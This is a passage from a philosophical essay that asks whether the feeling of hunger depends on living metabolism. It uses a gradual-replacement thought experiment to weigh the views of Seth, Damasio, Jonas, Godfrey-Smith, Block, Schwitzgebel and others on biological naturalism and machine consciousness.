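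The case of H.M. is evidence in the other direction. Surgeons had removed tissue from the inner part of both his temporal lobes to treat epilepsy, leaving him with severe amnesia. Hebben, Corkin and colleagues (1985), in *Diminished ability to interpret and report internal states*, examined him because he rarely commented on pain, hunger or thirst. His stomach, his hormones and the metabolism of his remaining brain cells still worked, so a living body that sends signals does not seem to be enough for a person to report hunger. It is harder to know whether he felt hungry and failed to mention it, or did not feel hungry.

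### Brain cells that stay alive

All of these patients have billions of living neurons that burn glucose and rebuild themselves, so Seth's biological naturalism predicts that they can have feelings. The view that feeling depends only on functional organisation predicts the same. The cases count against the claims that fear needs a living heart or that pain needs an insula, but few biological naturalists hold either view. Clinical evidence can show that people can feel without particular organs, but to show the same of cell metabolism, doctors would need a patient whose neurons kept signalling without it.

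Failures of brain metabolism don't provide such a patient. When the heart stops, a person loses consciousness within seconds, which both views predict because neurons deprived of oxygen soon stop signalling normally. For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation for about half an hour. Brain metabolism slows to a small fraction of its usual rate and electrical activity can cease, yet patients usually recover with their memories and personalities. So a person can survive a deep reduction in metabolism, but patients aren't awake during it to report whether they still feel anything.

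Deep brain stimulators, which doctors use mainly for movement disorders, can change a patient's mood within minutes, so a signal from a device that isn't alive can affect feeling. But the implanted electrodes act on living cells and replace none of them, so they don't separate signalling from metabolism either.

Patients' reports are usually the only direct evidence of their feelings. Relying on them is less of a problem here than it would be for Henrietta after her last operation. A man with a heart pump judges his fear with the same living brain as before, so we have no special reason to distrust his report, though it may suffer from the ordinary failings of memory and candour that affected the spinal studies.

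## Theories of why metabolism would matter to feeling

Biological naturalists need a positive reason to think that feeling requires life, because neither the clinical cases nor a failure of the replacement argument can show that cell metabolism matters to feeling.

According to Saad's *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a commentary on Seth by the philosopher Leonard Dung reduces the case that consciousness requires life to two premises: there is some feature that only living systems can have, and that feature is necessary for consciousness. A feature can meet one condition and fail the other. Among living animals, only birds have feathers, but bats fly without them, so feathers aren't necessary for flight. Lift is necessary for flight, but it isn't unique to birds, since aeroplanes have it too.

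### From blood sugar to the single cell

Seth starts with the idea that feelings come from the brain's predictions about the body, and that these predictions serve mainly to regulate it. The brain can treat such a prediction as a target and change the body to match it. Suppose Henrietta's brain expects a blood glucose level of 5 millimoles per litre and treats deviations of about 0.5 as normal. If it models the readings with a bell curve, a reading of x gives an error of (x − 5)² / (2 × 0.5²), which is 0.5 for a reading of 5.5 and 8 for a reading of 3. Her brain could remove the second error by learning to expect 3, but she would soon collapse. Instead it prompts her liver to release glucose and gets her to eat.

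Seth accepts that robots with real energy needs could have genuine, non-biological homeostasis, so regulation alone fails the first half of Dung's test. To connect feeling with life, he turns to the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the principle, living things persist by staying within the narrow range of states that they expect to be in. They do this by keeping down a quantity that one can write as

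F = −ln p(s) + D.

p(s) is the probability of the sensory signals s under the system's internal model. The term −ln p(s), known as surprise, is large when the signals are improbable. D measures how far the system's current guess is from the best guess its model allows. A system can't measure surprise directly, but because D is never negative, F is never smaller than surprise, so keeping F low also keeps surprise low.

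Seth argues that a cell maintaining its membrane reduces free energy, as perception does, and that the two reductions are in some physical sense the same thing. Hunger carries information about self-producing cells. If he is right, the predictions behind it are also a large-scale version of what each cell does to stay in existence.

The physics Seth cites doesn't establish this much. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, kT ln 2, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. That minimum applies to silicon chips as well as cells, so the principle ties inference to energy use but not to self-production, which chips lack. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute what the equivalence means. Some doubt that the free energy principle explains life at all. Brain Inspired's *How Life Gets its Meaning and Intelligence* introduces one of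 them, the philosopher Kathryn Nave, who prefers an account based on "closure of constraints", in which each part of an organism channels the processes that maintain the other parts.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, recommends that biological naturalists keep their view but drop the free energy principle. He thinks ambitious versions of the principle get the relation between action and perception backwards, because animals act to get things done, whether or not the results are predictable. A male funnel-web spider can live for years in his den, ambushing prey. Staying there minimizes surprises, but no female will come to him, so he has to leave to reproduce, despite the uncertainty. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether the timing was right, so better timing can't make their later sensations more predictable.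 Seth had answered an earlier form of this objection by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping things the same, since the spider is in perfect homeostatic health in his den.

The objection matters less for hunger than for most feelings. Hunger, thirst and breathlessness all concern staying within limits the body needs, so a theory that begins with self-maintenance explains them well. It explains lust and a parent's love less well, because these often lead animals to risk their own survival.

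Seth also distinguishes two claims about life and consciousness. The weaker, which he finds easier to defend, is that we can understand consciousness only in light of our nature as living things. This could be true even if Henrietta is still hungry after her last operation. Clock hands turn in the direction they do because the shadow on a northern sundial turned that way, but a clock doesn't need the sun. Similarly, her hunger might owe its character to a long history of metabolism without needing any metabolism now.

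The stronger claim is that consciousness depends on its living substrate. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes two readings of Seth on this point. On the weak reading, the relevant organisation can be specified in functional terms, but only living things can implement it. On the strong reading, which Seth favours, the function can't be separated from what carries it out. Henrietta's hunger would survive on the weak reading if the surgeons somehow preserved the organisation. Only the strong reading gives a reason to expect her hunger to fade while its organisation otherwise stays the same.

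Seth's most specific suggestion comes from the biochemist Nick Lane. Metabolism maintains a voltage across a bacterium's membrane, and Lane proposes that this voltage gives the cell an overall reading of how well it is doing, which he takes to be a physical basis for feeling. In animals, he thinks, mitochondria play a similar part, and anaesthetics work by disrupting them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that this is a demanding requirement, because thousands of proteins sit in the membrane and respond together when the field changes. A device that monitored its own condition by other means wouldn't count. Lane's proposal is partly testable, because anaesthesia removes consciousness. But a drug that disrupts mitochondria will also disrupt the signals of the cells they power, so even a successful test might not show which disruption removed consciousness.

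### Needs and what they mean to an organism

Antonio Damasio's account also rests on homeostasis but gives a larger role to the body as a whole. He distinguishes emotions, which are sets of bodily changes such as a racing heart, from feelings, which are the mind's experience of the body's condition. Feelings are good or bad because they show how well or badly the body is regulating itself. A creature with only automatic corrections could release stored sugar when it ran short, but one that felt hungry would also have a reason to remember where it last found food.

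In later work with Gil Carvalho, Damasio stresses that many of the nerve fibres that carry bodily signals lack insulation, and that in some places chemicals in the blood reach neurons directly. He concludes that the brain interacts too closely with the body's interior to be a distant observer of it. This makes Henrietta's artificial vagus nerve a poorer substitute than it first seemed, though it doesn't show that a better one is impossible. In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots out of soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors throughout, that would have to keep themselves within safe limits. They suggested that such machines might acquire something like feelings. The robots wouldn't make their own parts, so Damasio's account seems to require a vulnerable, regulated body more than metabolism in Boden's strongest sense.

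The philosopher Hans Jonas saw the beginnings of an inner life in an organism's need to metabolise. Unlike a stone, which goes on existing if nothing happens to it, an organism lasts only by continually exchanging matter with its surroundings. Jonas wrote, in a line that Seth uses as an epigraph, that "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". An organism can fail at this, so its own continuation is at stake in what it does. Jonas thought that we can recognise inner life in other creatures because we are organisms ourselves.

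Evan Thompson developed the idea within the enactive approach, which treats the mind as something a living creature does in dealing with its world. His standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is food only for a cell that has to metabolise it, so the cell's self-production gives its surroundings a meaning they would otherwise lack. Ezequiel Di Paolo added that self-production alone cannot explain why some situations are better than others for an organism, because a system either keeps it up or dies. The organism must also monitor how close it is to its limits and act before it reaches them.

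The best available answer to Lycan's question about why metabolising should matter to experience is that hunger is about a need, and a thing that doesn't have to make itself may have no needs of its own, only uses that other people have for it. Still, having a need is different from feeling it. A wilting plant needs water but may feel nothing, and Thompson has treated it as an open question whether all life is sentient. Feelings can also outlast what they are about. People who have lost a leg often feel pain in the missing foot, so we can't assume that Henrietta's hunger will stop once she no longer needs food.

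*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) presents the biologist Robert Rosen's version of the idea, in which a living system makes and repairs its own model of the future from within its own metabolism. A machine might anticipate events just as well, but outside agents would still have to build and maintain the parts that do the predicting. Rosen's condition therefore distinguishes Henrietta's original body from her final one, which technicians repair. It is less clear why she should stop feeling hungry because somebody else changes her components.

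### Brain waves and chemical signals

Godfrey-Smith gives life itself a smaller role. In his 2023 talk he suggests that experience depends on a combination of two features of nervous systems. One is the network through which particular cells affect one another. The other is the brain's large-scale rhythms, which scalp electrodes record as brain waves. These rhythms come partly from ion movements too weak to make a neuron fire, and they change with attention, sleep and anaesthesia.

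He relies on work with fruit flies by Bruno van Swinderen and colleagues. When a fly seemed to attend to a moving shape, its brain responded at 20 to 30 cycles per second. This response was much weaker in a sleep-like state. In a later experiment, flies saw a large object and a small one flickering at different rates. Flies normally prefer large objects, but when the experimenters activated a reward circuit to make the small one more attractive, the flies' fast brain rhythm synchronized with the small object's flicker.

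These experiments are about attention, and a fly might attend to something without experiencing it. Godfrey-Smith also argues from what experience is like. At any moment it has a focus and a background, and mood and energy level affect all of it. He thinks a diffuse pattern of activity that all the senses and the body can influence would naturally have this character. Mild hunger fits this description, since people often first notice it as general irritability. Block has asked him why flickering electric lights, which one might expect to disturb such rhythms, have no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith called it a good question but did not answer it.

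Godfrey-Smith says that an artificial system with analogous patterns "might not have to be alive", though it would have to produce them physically and not just model them in software. This isn't biological naturalism as Seth defines it, although Godfrey-Smith has defended a view under that name. According to a course handout from Sorbonne Université, in March 2026 he still denied that two systems doing exactly the same things, inside and out, could differ in consciousness.

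In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block suggests that consciousness may require both the brain's computations and the biological mechanisms that carry them out. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, describes this as a dispute over whether the computational role or the material realiser determines consciousness. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, contrasts Block with Cao. Cao thinks biology matters because nothing else can do the same job, whereas Block thinks it may matter even if something else could.

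Block's leading candidate is the way signals pass through a nervous system, from electrical to chemical and back to electrical. Pelczar quotes a 2022 post in which Block says that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly in this way, and that it would be foolish to assume this doesn't matter. But those systems also share water, proteins and a common ancestor, so we need a reason to single out their signalling. Godfrey-Smith explains the mix of electrical and chemical signalling without appealing to consciousness. A brain that worked only by releasing chemicals would be slow, and one with only electrical connections would be fast but hard to rewire through learning, so large nervous systems would probably use both anyway. He also can't see why alternating between them would help explain what experience is like.

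According to Block, clever machines are better candidates for consciousness than simple animals if computations matter, and the reverse is true if biological mechanisms matter. *Does consciousness require biology?* objects that neuroscientists find sophisticated computation even in the brains of ants. Our sympathy for ants might therefore reflect the kind of computation they perform, in which case it does not support the view that the underlying biological mechanisms matter.

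### Which operation would end the hunger

These theories disagree about when Henrietta would stop feeling hungry. In the second-to-last operation, devices take over each neuron's signalling while the rest of the cell goes on living. If neighbouring devices exchange digital signals, as Chalmers's chips do, most of the chemical transmission in her brain is then gone, and perhaps her brain waves are too. On Block's and Godfrey-Smith's views, she may therefore stop feeling hungry while her brain cells are still burning glucose and rebuilding themselves. On Seth's and Jonas's views, the final operation matters more because it ends self-production.

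We can also imagine a different last operation, in which the surgeons replace each cell with one that is made of other materials but still takes in fuel and rebuilds itself. The table shows what each theory seems to imply, although none of these philosophers and scientists has discussed Henrietta.

| Theory | Devices signal, cells stay alive | Devices only, no self-production | New materials that metabolise |
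|---|---|---|---|
| Seth (strong reading) | Uncertain, because living processes no longer carry the signals | No experience | Hunger possible |
| Damasio | Hunger likely if the brain still registers a regulated body | Depends on whether artificial regulation is enough | Hunger likely |
| Jonas and Thompson | Uncertain, because the need remains but devices respond to it | No hunger | Hunger possible |
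| Godfrey-Smith | Hunger only if the devices keep the large-scale patterns | The same | The same |
| Block (electrochemical proposal) | Hunger doubtful if chemical transmission stops | The same | Hunger only if the new cells signal electrochemically |

The last column shows how far each theory depends on metabolism. On Seth's theory, the rebuilt Henrietta would be an unfamiliar organism, and not a counterexample to the theory. *From Maps to Metabolism* and *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) both tie consciousness to self-production, and the latter states that this criterion does not in principle require any particular chemistry. Godfrey-Smith and Block could accept that the new cells were alive but deny that Henrietta felt anything, if the cells sent the wrong kind of signal. Lane's proposal falls in between, because it requires membranes with the right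 electrical fields as well as metabolism.

Block's and Godfrey-Smith's features also have no special connection with the body. If chips ended hunger by removing chemical transmission or brain waves, they would presumably end the experience of red in the same way. Their theories therefore give no reason to think hunger would be harder to preserve than the experience of colour.

### How the commentators apply the test

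Most criticism of Seth concerns the second half of Dung's test, whether the feature is necessary for consciousness. According to Saad, Dung finds no reason in Seth's article to think that any of his candidate features is necessary. Matthias Michel points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, if anything does. Our bodies digest food, fight infections and sleep dreamlessly without help from consciousness. Steve Fleming and Nicholas Shea likewise ask for a test of exclusivity, to find out whether features such as prediction and self-production occur only with consciousness or also accompany other abilities.

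These objections show that Seth lacks a certain kind of evidence, but they don't show that his claim is false. He says that life is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient. Metabolism could be necessary for feeling and still continue when feeling stops, just as human consciousness needs oxygen but a dreamless sleeper still has plenty of it. Comparing conscious with unconscious states in living people can't reveal a necessary condition that both states share. Most of the evidence in the science of consciousness comes from such comparisons, so Seth's claim may be hard to support even if it is true.

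The first half of the test is whether only living things can have the feature. According to Saad, Schwitzgebel contends in his commentary that a robot could produce itself and that desktop computers arguably already do. The point about desktop computers depends on a loose sense of self-production, since a computer restores its files and corrects its errors but doesn't make its chips. The point about robots is stronger, because robots that rebuilt one another from raw materials would meet even a strict definition. Unless they counted as alive, the feature wouldn't be unique to life.

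Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* turns this into a general dilemma. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI systems, build chips with continuous dynamics and construct robots with bodies. If biological naturalists choose a feature that machines may soon have, their theory will attribute consciousness to those machines. If they avoid such features, they can only pick ones that engineers haven't yet copied. Kleiner avoids the dilemma by defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single formal description captures what all conscious organisms have in common, but this definition doesn't mention metabolism. If, as he suggests, building something requires a formal description of it, the definition also rules out an artificial organism that is conscious in virtue of its design, even one that metabolised. Seth allows that such an organism is possible.

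Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, replies that biology plainly differs from computing, but that the question is why the difference should matter to consciousness. He doesn't claim that machines are likely to be conscious. *Diverse Intelligence* takes hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

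Saad also argues that if experience isn't physical, we should expect simple laws to connect it with the physical world, and laws that mentioned the messy details of biology wouldn't be simple. This argument counts against tying hunger to particular molecules or membranes, but less against tying it to self-production, which one can define in a sentence without mentioning chemistry.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* normally prints an author's response to the commentaries, but Seth's doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. In his article, he anticipates some of the criticism by suggesting that conscious experiences may bring together signals from the body and the world to guide action that matters for survival. Bacteria and sleeping people might not do this. A machine might, though, so the suggestion helps explain what separates conscious from unconscious life, but not why consciousness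 would require life.

### What kind of claim the biological naturalist is making

In a June 2026 post, *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalism into two "flavors". On Flavor One, ordinary computers can't achieve some broad kind of behaviour or cognitive functioning that consciousness requires, perhaps because they lack a metabolism. On Flavor Two, they could achieve all of it and still not be conscious, because consciousness also requires some fine-grained process that they lack. He reads Godfrey-Smith as an example of Flavor One, Searle as an example of Flavor Two, and Block as exploring both.

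If Flavor One is right, the surgeons will fail, and at some point Henrietta's behaviour will show it. Schwitzgebel thinks defenders of this flavour have to name an ability that consciousness requires and show that computers can't have it. He doubts they can, since the abilities in most leading scientific theories, such as sharing information widely within a system, seem like things a computer could do. Frogs may be conscious, and he sees no principle that would stop a machine from one day matching a frog's abilities.

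The replacement argument attacks Flavor Two. On this view, Henrietta would go on planning meals, complaining and choosing between soup and a sandwich, but without any hunger. Schwitzgebel objects that this makes consciousness psychologically idle. We would expect hunger to do something for the person who has it, yet everything we associate with hunger would continue without it. A metabolic theorist can answer that hunger has its effects in living people through metabolism, and that the devices now produce the same effects by other means. A person with a prosthetic leg walks without muscles in that leg, but it doesn't follow that leg muscles do nothing. This answers the charge of idleness, but it gives no reason to identify hunger with the metabolic way of producing those effects.

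Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, looks for the weakest claim about biology that would rule out conscious machines. This claim, which he calls the biological requirement, is that the laws of nature prevent anything from having an experience without having some biological state. It is weaker than the claim that every experience has a biological basis sufficient to produce it. The requirement would still hold if the basis of Henrietta's hunger were partly biological and partly something else, such as a reliable connection with her blood sugar, or if the basis were purely functional but the laws of nature allowed only a living brain to provide it.

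Saad doesn't defend the requirement, and admits that it is an imperfect guide. If we learned that subatomic particles had experiences, for example, the requirement would be false, but we might have learned nothing about machines. For metabolic replacement, its main limitation is that it covers only the end of the series. It implies that Henrietta feels nothing once no biological state remains, but a few living skin cells might be enough to satisfy it, so it doesn't determine when her hunger would fade or whether her hunger depends on the cells that once signalled it. A theory of feeling would have to specify which biological states hunger needs.

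### The argument from alien life

Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), agree with Cao, Godfrey-Smith and Block that a silicon chip probably can't do everything a neuron does. They accept that experience like ours might need cells very much like ours. But that is compatible with other kinds of experience in other materials, and they argue for these as follows:

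1. Over its whole history, the observable universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, meaning species capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.
4. Therefore consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

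The first premise's figure of a thousand civilisations looks cautious, but it may be too high if sophisticated life is rare enough. Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a survey in which the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. There are about a trillion galaxies, so a thousand civilisations would be one for every billion galaxies. However, the median estimate can be enormously uncertain when we know of only one case, and the paper they cite for the survey is titled *The timing of evolutionary transitions suggests intelligent life is rare*.

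The second premise relies on chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, and Brown and colleagues found thousands of alternative sets that also do well on some important measures. In the right surroundings, such as clouds of sulphuric acid, silicon might take over some of the roles that oxygen and nitrogen play in life on Earth, though Pober and Schwitzgebel concede that it almost certainly couldn't replace carbon as the backbone of large molecules. They count two substrates as substantially different if the basic molecular building blocks differ, so a carbon-based alien with unfamiliar amino acids would qualify. This broad definition makes the premise plausible, but the conclusion more modest than readers might expect from the word "substantially".

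To support the third premise, they extend cosmology's Copernican principle, the default assumption that we don't occupy a special position in the universe. They propose that, among behaviourally sophisticated beings, we aren't special with respect to consciousness either. If only 2 per cent of such species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. They suppose that at least 20 per cent are, or 200 out of a thousand, and think it unlikely that all 200 share our chemistry.

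How lucky we would be depends on what we compare ourselves with. Suppose that either 2 per cent of sophisticated species are conscious or all of them are. If we treat humanity as a random draw from all sophisticated species, the fact that we are conscious is fifty times more probable on the second hypothesis. If we treat ourselves as a random draw from the conscious ones, that fact is certain on both hypotheses and favours neither. Only conscious beings can wonder about their luck as we do, which gives a critic some reason to prefer the second comparison. Pober and Schwitzgebel also have a reason that doesn't depend on luck. They think a division between conscious and unconscious species should correspond to some important difference in what the species can do, and they see no reason why a different set of amino acids should make such a difference.

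Even if all three premises are true, the argument does not undermine the claim that feeling requires metabolism. The aliens in the premises have evolved, and for the chemical reasons Pober and Schwitzgebel give, they are living things that take in energy and maintain themselves. Seth's view allows for a universe full of conscious creatures with strange biochemistry. The argument is a stronger objection to the view that consciousness depends on the particular molecules of animals on Earth, and perhaps to Block's proposal, if some of the aliens lack electrochemical signalling. Pober and Schwitzgebel respond to the metabolic view only in a note, where they say that neither Godfrey-Smith nor Seth gives clear positive grounds for making metabolism or self-production a strict requirement, and that both processes could probably occur in many materials.

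Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether their conclusion extends to computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that a substrate can't support consciousness until we have reason to think it can, and that the argument from aliens gives us no such reason for present-day chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept unfamiliar substrates, it is arbitrary to exclude silicon. He thinks anyone who excludes it should show either that chips can't support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour or that silicon has some other disadvantage.

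Pober's position implies that we shouldn't yet credit Henrietta's chips with hunger after her last operation, while Schwitzgebel's implies that we shouldn't rule it out merely because of what the chips are made of. Neither position depends on whether she metabolises. Pober would presumably also be cautious about chips that rebuilt themselves, until somebody gave him a reason to think that rebuilding mattered.
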